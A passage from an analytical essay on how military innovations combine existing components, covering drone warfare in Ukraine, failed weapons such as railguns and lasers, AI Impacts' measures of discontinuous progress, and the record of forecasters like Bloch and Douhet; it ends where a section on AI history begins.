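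The institute's researchers estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones never reached their target, depending on the place and the pilot, and that many of those that hit an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. Zelensky's figure of 820,000 hits fits this reasonably well. If Ukraine used 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, about 18 percent succeeded, or fewer, since the total also includes hits by larger, reusable drones.

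The low price of drones makes up for their failures. If only one drone in twenty destroyed a vehicle and each cost $500, the attacker would spend $10,000 to destroy a tank worth millions. *Beast in the Machine* (Dougherty, 2026), an Air Force reserve colonel's book on robotic weapons, compares this with the Second World War, when German anti-aircraft gunners spent about $107,000 for each heavy bomber they shot down, roughly the cost of an American B-17.

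In Ukraine such weapons have so far mostly helped the defender, although Dougherty expects them to give the attacker a crushing advantage unless armies change their form. Troops and vehicles that move within about 15 kilometres of the front risk being seen and hit, so neither army can easily gather a force large enough to break through. Drones are decisive against an army that attacks in armoured columns, as Russia did in 2022, but they have not won the war for either side.

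### Who saw it coming

Metz and Kievit listed "fire ant warfare" among the possible features of a second stage of the revolution. The phrase came from Martin Libicki, an American defence analyst, who in 1994 imagined large numbers of small, cheap devices overwhelming tanks and ships. He was right about the economics but could not say what the devices would be.

The most specific early warning that Dougherty cites came from the US Naval Postgraduate School. In 2006 midshipmen on a project there built a remote-controlled plane that could attack parked aircraft, for just under $300, not counting the explosive. A thesis from the project described a scenario in which insurgents used one to destroy a $200 million C-17 transport. Nineteen years later, in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack bombers on their airfields. Ukraine claimed to have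 hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought the number was about half that, with around ten destroyed.

In a 2014 essay, T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, argued that small, cheap and numerous weapons would overtake a few expensive ones, and he pointed to commercial drones as a source. Well-funded armies were still buying few FPV drones when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the drones did not reach the front in large numbers until 2023.

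### How fast each side copied the other

Russian volunteers and factories were supplying FPV drones in large numbers within about a year of Ukraine's first attacks with them. Both armies then learned to jam the radio link, which made many of the drones useless until engineers changed frequencies. In 2024 Russian units began using drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which jamming cannot affect, and Ukrainian units had their own within months. Both sides also counter jamming with software that holds the drone on its target for the last few hundred metres.

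A larger drone spread in a similar way. Iran's Shahed-136 has a piston engine and a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, and it steers by satellite navigation to a position set before launch. Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukrainian cities in September 2022 and then built its own. The United States copied the design, at about $35,000 each, and stationed its first squadron of these drones in the Middle East in December 2025.

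Both sides used one-way attack drones of this type in the war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The American command in the region said its forces had never used them in combat before. The American drones played a small part in an attack that relied mainly on aircraft and missiles. Iran fired far more drones, at American bases and at the Gulf states that hosted them. Defenders shot most of them down, often with missiles that cost many times as much as the drone, but one drone killed six American soldiers at a post in Kuwait.

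Iran's drones did not stop the bombing. Their larger effect was probably on shipping, since few tankers would risk the Strait of Hormuz in the first weeks of the war. Iran also threatened the strait with missiles and mines, so it is unclear how much of this effect was due to the drones. CSBA had warned in 2010 that Iran might one day be able to affect the flow of oil there, but its warning concerned missiles, mines and naval craft.

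### Why the lags differ

Counting only hardware, small drones had a longer integration lag than precision strike, about eight years compared with two. This is surprising because hobbyists could build small drones, while precision strike required satellites, radar aircraft and billions of dollars.

The American armed forces planned precision strike for decades, as the Air Force had planned the Atlas missile after 1954. They paid for the missing parts and had units waiting to use them, so little time passed once the last part worked. No army planned or ordered the FPV drone, whose parts were developed for phones, model aircraft and racing. The machine gun was in a similar position in the 1880s, when it was on sale but no war had made a European army take it seriously. Once Ukraine was at war and short of shells, its volunteers needed about a year to make the drone decisive. If the table counts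 the units and workshops they set up as one of the parts, the lag falls to one year.

The sources of the parts also explain why cheap drones were easier to copy than American precision strike. A country that wanted to copy American precision strike had to build its own satellites and radar aircraft, and few could. Russia and Ukraine bought many of their drone motors, batteries and cameras from the same Chinese suppliers, and could take apart any drone that landed without exploding.

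## Combinations that never arrived, and how the waits compare

Every weapon described so far was eventually built. People remember the aircraft carrier and the intercontinental missile because they worked, and anyone who studies only such cases will conclude that finished components always get combined eventually. Weapons that were never completed leave fewer records, because their laboratories close and few historians write about them.

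Hundley thinks failed revolutions are probably as common as successful ones, and describes where they fail, with examples. The last column shows whether anyone else completed the combination.

| Where it fails | Hundley's example | Who succeeded instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The device is impractical | Nuclear-powered aircraft | Nobody |
| The device works but makes no usable weapon | Electromagnetic gun | Nobody |
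| Nobody knows how to use the weapon | Machine gun in continental Europe before 1900 | British colonial forces |
| The concept is incomplete | British carriers that did not park aircraft on deck | United States and Japan |
| Officers find the concept unacceptable | Machine gun in the regular British army | Germany |
| The concept needs too much reorganisation | All-tank units in the British army | Germany |
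| The concept does not fit national strategy | Tanks in the French army, which planned a defensive war | Germany |

In the last five rows, one armed force missed a combination that another completed. The British tank is the clearest example. In exercises on Salisbury Plain in the late 1920s, an armoured force drove 25 miles through the defenders' position. German observers learned from this. The British generals rejected the tank units that the writers J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart demanded, partly to protect the traditional regiments and partly, Hundley suggests, because the two men's strident arguments turned the army against them.

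His estimate therefore covers both how often armed forces miss a combination that is open to them and how often a combination never arrives anywhere. He has plenty of evidence that armed forces often miss one. How often one never arrives is much less clear, and for that he has three recent examples: the nuclear-powered aircraft, the electromagnetic gun and the high-energy laser.

### Three failures since 1999

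In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected a nuclear-powered bomber to stay in the air almost indefinitely. Engineers had working reactors, but a reactor-powered engine and the shielding to protect the crew were together far too heavy. The United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion before President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961. By then tankers could refuel bombers in flight and missiles were entering service, so the Air Force no longer needed the aircraft. A missile has no crew to shield, and in October 2025 Russia said that its nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, had flown 14,000 kilometres in a test. The idea may yet produce a weapon, although it is hard to see what Burevestnik adds to the missiles Russia already has.

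An electromagnetic gun drives a projectile with electric current instead of an explosive charge. Hundley reports that the experimental guns of the 1970s and 1980s fired projectiles at several kilometres a second but wore out parts of the barrel, sometimes after a single shot. The US Navy tried again from 2005 and gave up in 2021. Japan continued, and in the summer of 2025 its researchers fired a gun from a test ship at a target vessel. They say a barrel now lasts at least 120 shots, which is progress but still short of a practical weapon, since a conventional naval gun barrel lasts for thousands of shots. American plans for a new class of battleship, announced in December 2025, include an electromagnetic gun.

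The laser has come furthest. Hundley wrote in 1999 that every attempt to make a useful laser weapon had failed but that "the jury is still out", since the Air Force was planning to mount one in an aircraft to shoot down ballistic missiles. That laser destroyed a test missile in 2010. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next year because the aircraft would have had to fly too close to the launch site.

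Engineers then turned to easier targets for the laser, such as small drones a few kilometres away. A beam spreads as it travels, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance. At 5 kilometres it is 1,600 times as intense as at 200 kilometres, even before counting what the air absorbs. Small drones are also slow and thin-skinned. Meanwhile, industry had developed efficient electric lasers for cutting and welding metal, and the spread of cheap drones had led armies to want shots that cost a few dollars each. Israel disclosed in May 2025 that it had shot down enemy drones with prototype lasers, and its army received the first Iron Beam, a more powerful system, that December. Britain plans to put a laser on a destroyer from 2027. None of these weapons has been decisive so far, and cloud and dust weaken all of them.

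The US Air Force first shot down a drone with a laser in 1973, 52 years before the Iron Beam delivery. In 1999 the laser looked like a failure, but it still needed a better light source and a suitable target. Statisticians call such a case *censored* because the observer knows only how long the wait has lasted so far. Leaving out censored cases makes waits look shorter than they are, because the longest waits have not ended.

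### The cases side by side

The table lists the dates from the earlier cases. Methods and organisation count as components, and the electric factory is included as a civilian comparison. Missile accuracy has no row because it was an improvement to one component of a weapon already in service. All times are in years.

| Case and arrival date | Components counted | Longest wait | Integration lag | Warning time |
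| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine gun in Europe, 1914 | Gun, method, an army willing to adopt it | 35 to 44 (gun) | 9 or less | 16 |
| Electric factory, 1920s | Motor, adapted machine tools, cheap power, new layout | 35 to 44 (motor) | About 10 at most | Not established |
| British air defence, 1939 | Control rooms, observers, radar, guidance method, fighters, filter room | 21 (control rooms) | 1 | 3 |
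| German armoured force, 1939 | Armoured division, radio, dive bomber | 4 (division) | 2 | 10 to 19 |
| Carrier strike force, 1941 | Flight deck, mass launches, bombs and torpedoes, refuelling at sea | 15 (flight deck) | 2 | 24 |
| Defended carrier force, 1944 | The same, plus radar, fighter direction, combat information centre | 18 (flight deck) | 1 | None |
| Intercontinental missile, 1959 | Rocket, light warhead, guidance, re-entry body | 5 (warhead) | 1 | 13 |
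| Precision strike, 2003 | Guided bombs, stealth, satellite navigation, tracking radar, fast links | 31 (laser-guided bomb) | 2 | 20 to 34 |
| FPV drone, 2023 | Grenade, motors and batteries, sensors, software, video link, trained units | 62 (grenade) | 1 | 9 to 17 |

Two of the warning times are new. The one for air defence starts in 1936, when Henry Tizard asked for the interception trials. The one for the armoured force starts with the British tank writers of the 1920s, although they did not forecast every part of what Germany built.

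The longest wait varies from 4 years to 62, while the integration lag is one or two years in every military case except the machine gun. The lag is this regular partly because methods and organisation are counted as components. If only hardware were counted, the lag would be 35 to 44 years for the machine gun and about eight for the drone, though still one for the missile.

The longest wait is the least reliable figure in the table, because every weapon contains something old and a historian can lengthen the wait by listing an older part. The drone's wait is 62 years only because the table includes its grenade, and the carrier's would be much longer if the table included its steel hull.

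The carrier strike force shows how far the figures move under other dating rules:

| Dating rule | Longest wait | Integration lag | Warning time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready dates, to service in numbers (1941) | 15 | 2 | 24 |
| Ready dates, to the first battle that carriers dominated (1942) | 16 | 3 | 25 |
| First demonstrations, to service in numbers (1941) | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| First demonstrations, to the first demonstration of the whole (the Panama exercise, 1929) | 18 | 3 | 12 |

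The lag rises from 2 years to 15 only when the rule counts a component from its first trial but the whole system from its entry into service. Popular accounts often do this, because first flights and first firings are easy to look up. The same mismatch raises the lag for precision strike from 2 years to 10.

### What nine chosen cases can show

One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The machine gun shows that a weapon does not always arrive as soon as its hardware is ready, and the R-7 shows that an intercontinental missile did not need a light warhead.

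The table is weak evidence of how common long integration lags are. None of the eight weapons has a lag above ten years if methods count as components. But if 31 percent of all combined weapons had longer lags, eight random draws would still include none of them about one time in 20, since 0.69 to the eighth power is about 0.05. These eight were also not drawn at random. They are famous and come mostly from great powers, and four of them belong to one world war and share some of the same people and pressures. The table also leaves out the laser, which had the kind of long wait that such a list tends to miss.

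### Counting progress in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compiled a larger collection, but to find out how often technologies improve abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, including ship size, bridge length and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Grace (2020) counts 37 in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the group's summary of the results.

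AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how to express a jump in years:

1. Find the previous record and the rate at which records had been rising.
2. Divide the size of the new improvement by that rate, which gives the years of normal progress it represents.
3. Subtract the years that actually passed since the previous record.

Suppose the last record was 600 units, progress had been two units a year, and someone reaches 800 five years later. The 200-unit improvement equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so after subtracting the five years that passed, the jump is 95 years. A jump of more than 100 years counts as large. It counts as robust if a researcher judges that it clearly breaks with the earlier trend.

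Grace lists ten events that caused large, robust jumps, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first atomic bombs and the first intercontinental missile. About a third of the trends that Grace's group studied had at least one such jump. The group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats that share as a loose upper limit for technology in general. Lists of failures usually have the opposite bias.

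AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the atomic bomb about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive energy per kilogram. Gunpowder had about 0.5 times the energy of TNT per kilogram around the year 800, and the best explosive of 1942 had 1.85 times, so the figure doubled roughly every 600 years. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, had about 4,500 times the energy of TNT per kilogram, even counting its casing. That is a little over 11 more doublings, or about 6,800 years at the earlier rate. Other plausible trend lines still give more than 3,000 years.

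The size of the missile's jump is less certain. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* measures how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic, and puts the R-7 of 1957 about 500 years ahead of the earlier trend. The fastest crossing averaged 138 knots in 1937 and 288 knots in 1945, a gain of 18 knots a year. At that rate, reaching the missile's speed of about 10,000 knots would have taken some 536 years from 1945, and only 12 had passed. But if speed had been growing by a steady percentage, about 9 percent a year, the jump would be less than 30 years. The group says the true figure is at least 100, but that margin allows for doubt about the missile's speed and not about the shape of the trend. Eight years of aircraft records are weak evidence for either trend.

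The date also differs from the one in the table of cases, because AI Impacts uses the 1957 test flight and the table uses entry into service in 1959.

Grace explains why the jump had to be so big. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air and the curve of the earth, a missile that is to travel a distance R must reach a speed of about

v = √(gR)

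where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The shortest Atlantic crossing requires a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots. A slower rocket does not cross at all and leaves no mark on the record. Rockets could therefore improve smoothly for years while the Atlantic record belonged to aircraft, and then take it by a factor of more than 20. Grace points out that anyone watching both trends could have predicted the jump. The first non-stop Atlantic flight, in 1919, was similar. Aircraft had been getting faster than ships for years, but their speed did not count until they had the range.

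### Why a jump is not a victory

Energy per kilogram matters to whoever has to carry the bomb. Somebody paying for destruction would also ask what it cost. AI Impacts estimated this in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
| --- | --- |
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, with the cost of the Manhattan Project | $111,000 |

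On these figures, the first atomic bombs cost at least as much as ordinary explosives, and probably more. The evidence is weak, though. The cost of making one more bomb is based on a remark by the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, who told an admiral just before take-off that the bomb cost about $25 million, and the prices of conventional explosives leave out the bomb casings.

A large bomb also destroys less than its energy suggests. By the cube-root rule, the area a blast flattens grows only with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a 15-kiloton bomb flattens about as much as 600 one-ton bombs. In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 B-29 bombers carrying about 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the same damage at Hiroshima. Replacing 220 aircraft with one was an enormous military gain, but much smaller than the more than 2,000-fold increase in energy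 per kilogram.

Even that gain did not settle the contest with the Soviet Union. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that nuclear bombs were about ten times cheaper than conventional bombing by 1950, and that a four-year lead would have been decisive. Readers pointed out that the United States had a lead of just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949, and could not dictate terms. Some thought it could have done so and chose not to. The stronger objections concern the other components. The country had about 50 bombs in 1948, and its propeller-driven bombers would have faced jet fighters. The Soviet army could also have marched into Western Europe while the bombs were falling. Christiano may be right about a later date, since the stockpile reached about 300 in 1950. The bomb's own jump in capability came in 1945, 14 years before the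 first intercontinental missiles entered service.

Some of the ten jumps had little effect. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 sent shells about 40 kilometres into the air and hit Paris from 120 kilometres away. Its shells carried a small payload, and the gun wore out its barrels and was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds and lost money for years. Then in 1866 it laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable, which caused another large jump. Grace doubts that the cable strictly needed such a big ship.

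These examples fit a broader pattern in the data. Grace separates measures of overall performance or value from *features*, which are good to have but are not the main point. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting doubtful ones, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. A designer can push one feature a long way by giving up everything else, as the builders of the Paris Gun did with range.

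A weapon can also be decisive without a jump in the obvious measure. AI Impacts found that breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear, brought no jump in rate of fire, because other guns of the time already fired about as fast. Yet in 1866 Prussian infantry with breech-loaders heavily defeated Austrian infantry who still loaded from the muzzle. The Prussians could reload lying down, while the Austrians had to stand.

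## Who recognised the combination in advance

The warning times for the nine cases run from none at all to 34 years, but they leave out how much of each forecast was right. A forecaster has four separate things to get right:

1. That a component matters.
2. That particular components can work together as a new weapon.
3. Roughly when the combined system will arrive.
4. What to do about it, such as what to buy, how to reorganise or what to stop relying on.

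The table shows scores for twelve forecasts on all four. A date counts as right if it was within a few years of the arrival, or if the forecast gave a range that included it.

| Forecast | Component | Combination | Date | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gatling on his gun, by 1877 | Yes | No | None given | No |
| Mustin on carrier strikes, by 1917 | Yes | Yes | None given | Yes |
| British tank writers, 1920s | Yes | Partly | None given | Partly |
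| Tizard on guiding fighters, 1936 | Yes | Yes | None given | Yes |
| Naval War College on carriers, 1937 | Yes | Partly | None given | Partly |
| Von Kármán's group on missiles, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Bush on missiles, 1945 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clarke on missiles, 1946 | Yes | Yes | None given | Yes |
| Von Neumann's committee on missiles, 1954 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Westmoreland on precision strike, 1969 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
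| Ogarkov's officers on precision strike, to 1984 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Hammes on cheap drones, 2014 | Yes | Yes | None given | Yes |

Some of these scores are generous. Bush gets credit for a component only because of his 1944 warning about the hydrogen bomb. The tank writers saw what tanks could do but wanted units made up almost entirely of tanks. Westmoreland told his audience that the army was no more than ten years away from an automated battlefield, but it took 34 years.

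### A war of entrenchments

In *The Future of War in Its Technical, Economic and Political Relations* (1898), the Polish banker Jan Bloch argued that a war between the great powers of Europe would end in stalemate. He had helped to finance Russia's railways and had no military career. He sets out the argument step by step in an interview with the English journalist W. T. Stead for the 1899 translation.

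The first component was the magazine rifle, which fired several rounds before the soldier had to reload. Bloch reckoned that a soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870. The new bullet also flew much flatter, staying about five feet above the ground, so it could hit anyone in its path. Older bullets climbed into the air and came down on a single spot, so they were harmless for most of their flight.

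Smokeless powder was the second component. Riflemen a mile away could now stay hidden while they fired, because no cloud of smoke gave away their position. The third component was the trench, which protected them from return fire. He cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench would put 336 of 400 attackers out of action as they crossed the last 300 yards.

Fast-firing rifles, smokeless powder and trenches made one another more useful. Smoke from the rifle would have drawn artillery fire onto the soldier using it, and a trench was far harder to storm when the men in it could fire quickly. Bloch expected a belt about a thousand paces wide between the armies that nobody could cross alive, and battles that lasted for days without a clear winner. He predicted that the two European alliances would field some ten million men, and that hunger and bankruptcy would settle the war.

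Much of what Bloch predicted happened. By the end of 1914 the armies in France and Belgium had dug in along a line of about 700 kilometres that moved only a few miles either way for most of the next three years. H. G. Wells wrote in a 1916 essay, reposted by HackerNoon, that Bloch had seemed discredited in August 1914 and that by December "the world was entrenched at his feet." The strain of the war also helped bring down the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires.

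Bloch also made some clear mistakes:

- He thought the rifle would dominate, and that opposing batteries would largely destroy each other early in a battle. Artillery caused more than half the casualties on the Western Front.
- Stead suggested that armies firing so fast would run out of ammunition. He replied that there is always plenty of powder and shot, but every major army ran short of shells within months.
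- He expected rifle calibres to shrink to three millimetres so that a soldier could carry 575 cartridges. Armies kept calibres of 6.5 to 8 millimetres.
- He thought no modern state could carry a great war through to victory. This one lasted more than four years, because governments borrowed, printed money and rationed food, and the Allies won it.

His forecast of hunger is harder to judge. Germans did go hungry, but Harrison's *Myths of the Great War* (2014) includes among those myths the belief that the Allies used food to strangle Germany. This only slightly weakens the forecast, because he based it on the loss of workers to the army as well as the loss of imports.

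History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* says that Bloch was right about the power of defence but wrong to conclude that governments would not go to war. This is slightly unfair, because he told Stead that nations might well try to fight such a war and that the attempt would be suicide.

### How officers answered him

By Bloch's own account in the interview, the Tsar sent the book to his War Ministry, where a council of experts found some mistakes but recommended it to all staff officers. General Mikhail Dragomirov objected to one claim, that the bayonet was finished. He believed cold steel would always decide a battle in the end. Bloch replied that cold steel had caused only one percent of German deaths in the war of 1870.

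The Spectator reviewed the English edition on 11 November 1899, a month into the Boer War. The reviewer agreed that a long and bloody stalemate was the likeliest result of a war between the great powers, but doubted Bloch's claim that a direct attack would need odds of eight to one. The reviewer compared this with the first battles in South Africa, where British troops had driven the Boers from two positions with much smaller odds. The ratio also looks high beside Bloch's own figures. If 100 defenders stop 336 men, about 440 attackers could reach them with equal numbers, unless they had to cross much more than 300 yards.

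The reviewer also thought the book neglected attacks by night. A month later, the Highland Brigade marched through the dark towards Boer trenches at Magersfontein. The Boers opened fire at first light, before the brigade had spread out, and pinned it down for most of the day. But Britain sent a much larger army and within months had beaten the main Boer forces by going round such positions. The Boer War therefore supported Bloch's view of frontal attacks but not his view that winning was impossible.

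He took his case to the Royal United Service Institution in London in 1901. Edwin Mead, an American peace campaigner who wrote an introduction to the book, claims that he out-argued the officers, but Mead was an admirer. The war in Manchuria three years later gave officers a stronger argument against him. Japanese infantry repeatedly took Russian trenches, with terrible losses, and Japan won. Many European observers concluded that a determined enough army could still attack successfully.

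The historian Michael Howard writes in *The Great War* that most professional officers knew of Bloch's study and understood how the new weapons helped defenders, so ignorance was not the main problem. They also agreed that no economy could bear a long war, as the German planner Alfred von Schlieffen had warned in 1909, and concluded that the war would have to be short. Bloch had expected fear of a stalemate to stop generals from fighting, but the German staff planned to beat France before a stalemate could set in. After 1914 the German commander Erich von Falkenhayn came close to Bloch's view. According to Howard, he decided that battlefield victories could not be decisive and set out to bleed his enemies to death.

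Bloch correctly identified the components and their combination. He gave no date but tied his forecast to the next great war, and he was right that the parts were already in service. He urged governments to settle disputes by arbitration, but had little advice for an army that had to fight anyway. The Hague conference of 1899 set up a court of arbitration but could not agree on disarmament.

### A decisive weapon without its components

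In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian officer Giulio Douhet argued that nothing could reliably stop a bomber, so a country should put most of its military effort into bombers and strike first. The bombers would destroy the enemy's air force on the ground, then attack cities with explosives, fire and gas until the population demanded peace. Armies and navies would only have to hold on in the meantime.

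Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell made a similar case in the United States, with more attention to factories and transport. In July 1921 his aircraft sank the Ostfriesland, a captured German battleship, although she was at anchor with nobody aboard to fire back or repair the damage. A court-martial convicted him of insubordination in 1925 after he publicly attacked his superiors.

Hundley argues that strategic bombing became a revolution only once nuclear weapons and long-range means of delivering them existed. That leaves open whether Douhet and Mitchell deserve credit for foresight.

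Douhet's forecast of the next war was mostly wrong. British radar and fighters stopped the German daylight attacks of 1940. Allied bombers dropped more than a million tons of bombs on Germany and did enormous damage, but Germany surrendered only after armies had overrun it. British planners had estimated in 1937 that bombing might kill 600,000 people in the first 60 days of a war, but it killed about 60,000 British civilians in nearly six years.

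The false alarm about bombers weighed on British ministers in the crises of the 1930s, but it also led them to fund radar and fighters. A warning can turn out wrong because it prompted a good defence, and it would be harsh to mark a forecaster down for that.

The intercontinental missile did much of what Douhet had promised for the bomber. It passed over armies, nobody could reliably stop it and it threatened whole cities. On that reading he was 38 years early, and he deserves credit for describing what a decisive weapon might do. But he did not recognise the combination, because he did not name the missing component, an explosive thousands of times more powerful than TNT. He was confident that existing bombs and poison gas would be enough. He also expected bombing to win wars quickly, while the main effect of nuclear missiles has been to deter attack.

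### Experts who were wrong

Hundley reprints two tables of failed predictions from *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 anthology by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky. One has 11 civilian examples, including Lord Kelvin's claim that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. The other has nine from soldiers, sailors and politicians.

Six of the nine concern weapons. A French infantry director told members of parliament in 1910 that the machine gun would change "absolutely nothing", and Douglas Haig reportedly called it overrated in 1914. In 1922 Franklin Roosevelt thought it highly unlikely that aircraft could sink a fleet under battle conditions. Two French generals dismissed tanks in 1939. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives.

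The other three are about readiness. On 13 May 1940, the day the Germans crossed the Meuse, General Charles Huntziger saw no urgent need to reinforce Sedan. On 4 December 1941, the Secretary of the Navy promised that the Navy would not be caught napping. In 1864, General John Sedgwick was teasing soldiers for ducking from distant sharpshooters and was shot moments later, though that was more bad luck than a bad forecast.

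These tables are poor evidence about experts in general. The anthology collects mistakes, so it cannot show how often experts were right, and such popular collections are not always accurate. For example, nobody has found good evidence that Thomas Watson of IBM said the world needed only five computers.

Hundley concludes that experts are not always reliable, and that they are least reliable when they have a stake in the old way of doing things. The second point fits the generals but not Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years and flew two years later. Wright had every reason to want flight sooner, and he knew as much about it as anyone alive.

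### Signals and a standing watch

In the same study, Hundley argues that outsiders can see much of a military revolution coming. The original invention is often accidental and hidden, but turning a new device into doctrine and units means persuading many people who can refuse, which usually produces public argument and trials. He lists five places to look. The examples are from the cases, and only the last is Hundley's.

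| Where to look | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Newspapers and the military, scientific and trade press | Articles by Ogarkov and his colleagues in the 1980s |
| Arms sales, legal and illegal | Several firms selling machine guns by 1885 |
| Weaker forces trying to leapfrog stronger ones | The Islamic State group's drones over Mosul, 2017 |
| Leading forces trying to discredit an idea | Battleship officers' resistance to naval aviation |
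| Research and military trials | British tank exercises on Salisbury Plain |

Hundley suggests that the more vehemently a leading force argues against something new, the more likely it is to be important. That seems too simple, because established services attacked both Mitchell's claim that aircraft could sink battleships and the claim that bombing alone could win a war. They were wrong about the first, as Japanese aircraft showed when they sank two British capital ships at sea in December 1941, but largely right about the second.

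To turn these signals into judgements, Hundley proposes a permanent watch:

1. Search the whole world, mainly in open sources, for every vision of a new way of fighting, however far-fetched, and keep a running list.
2. Remove only ideas that break basic physics or engineering, such as antigravity. It is safer to keep a doubtful idea than to throw out a good one.
3. Monitor each remaining candidate for years, using spies and intercepted communications where open sources are not enough.
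4. Set hurdles that a candidate must clear, and reassess it as it matures.

An intelligence agency could do the collecting and a research organisation could do the assessing. Hundley names DARPA, which had paid for his study, as the obvious candidate for the assessing.

The second step is the most useful because it should prevent errors like Bush's dismissal of the long-range missile in 1945. A watch would have kept the missile on its list, with the bomb's weight and the rocket's accuracy as the problems to be solved.

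However, Hundley does not test the procedure on past cases or estimate how many candidates the list would hold and how many would fail. He also reports what people in 1999 considered the core of the next revolution, including long-range precision fire, information warfare and networks linking many systems. Some of those ideas mattered a great deal, but they did not include cheap drones carrying old grenades.

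He argues that organisations must also act on what they notice. The British and French armies knew about the ideas behind the German armoured attack well before 1940 and did not respond adequately. Drawing on Andrew Grove, the former head of Intel, he says organisations typically deny a threat first, then find ways to avoid it, and only later act. His remedies include having officers with conventional careers sponsor new ideas and promoting the juniors who practise them. Moffett and Reeves gave American naval aviation something close to this, which the Royal Navy lacked.

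### Finding prophets afterwards

One reason to distrust all the successful forecasts is that historians found them by starting with a weapon that already existed and looking back for someone who had described it. Chamberlain (2016), in *State, Society, and War*, raises this objection to studies of military revolutions in general. He writes that every successful American general has weighed less than 400 pounds, but so have nearly all the unsuccessful ones, so studying only successes cannot show which features mattered.

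A prediction can look impressive through luck alone. If 200 people each make an independent, vague guess that has a 2 percent chance of matching some later event, the chance that at least one guess matches is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent.

Forecasts of a weapon so terrible that it would end war were common enough that some were bound to seem prescient after 1945. Dynomight quotes Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, telling a friend in 1876 that he wished he could make such a weapon. The novelist Edward Bulwer-Lytton had already imagined one in *The Coming Race*, and Rudyard Kipling told Stead that he was counting on the invention of a machine certain to kill half the men in any battle. Clarke's 1946 essay deserves more credit because it named the components and described what they would do together.

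A fairer test is to score every claim in a document. Bloch does well despite the errors about artillery, shells and calibres, because the central claim was specific and surprising and depended on a mechanism. The 1937 Naval War College pamphlet also does well.

In 1994, Krepinevich expected armed forces to find and hit far more targets, over a larger area and in less time. He thought that falling prices for information technology and borrowing from civilian industry might make it easy for rivals to compete. This describes the war in Ukraine fairly well, although he had much larger weapons in mind and said that precise prediction was impossible.

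Chamberlain also agrees with Hundley that it usually takes a battle to convince people. Krepinevich gives two counter-examples: navies moved from wood and sail to steel and turbines without a major war to prompt them, and armed forces everywhere quickly accepted that nuclear weapons had changed warfare. He also notes that the French army saw the German campaign in Poland in 1939 but did not change enough.

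### People who knew and could not say

Secrecy creates the opposite bias, because a historian who reads only what people published will date recognition too late. Von Neumann and Teller gave their forecast of a light hydrogen bomb to an Air Force board in 1953, not to the public. The physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

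Hundley knows of only two twentieth-century revolutions without public signals beforehand, the atomic bomb and the stealth aircraft, and he is unsure whether stealth counts as a revolution. British air defence looks like a third. People on the coast could see the radar towers, but the government hid their purpose. The idea of an atomic bomb was already public, since Wells had described atomic bombs dropped from aeroplanes in *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel that Szilard read in 1932.

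Secrecy also kept apart people who each knew about one component, such as the Naval War College's instructors and the Navy's radar researchers in 1937. It did not always impair the judgement of people who knew about a weapon. In June 1945 Szilard and several colleagues warned in the Franck Report, which Dynomight quotes, that the United States could keep the atomic bomb to itself for no more than a few years. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

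But secrecy explains few of the failures. Machine guns were on open sale, German officers watched the British tank exercises, and anyone could buy a racing drone.

### The date

Forecasters got the date wrong more often than anything else. All twelve in the table recognised an important component, and eight described the right combination, but only two gave a date that was about right. Of those two, von Kármán's group forecast a ten-year range, and von Neumann's committee helped to launch the programme whose date it was estimating. Among the others, Bush's date was too late, Westmoreland's and the Soviet officers' dates were too early, and Douhet expected bombers to decide the next war.

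Five of the twelve recommended the right response, and fewer predicted the date accurately. Armed forces often ignored the good advice.

The date of a combination depends on when its last component is ready, and most forecasters did not know which component that would be. Mustin could not have said in 1917 when aircraft would carry a bomb big enough to sink a battleship, and Clarke had no way to know how soon physicists would make a hydrogen bomb light enough for a rocket. Demand was also uncertain. Hammes could not have known in 2014 which war would make armies buy cheap drones in large numbers, or when it would start.

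## Combined components in the history of AI

Some advances in AI, like some weapons, combined parts that people had developed separately for other purposes. The clearest example is the jump in image recognition in 2012. Other advances look just as sudden from outside but involved no new part. They happened because one system became a little more reliable at every step of a long task.

### Image recognition, 2012

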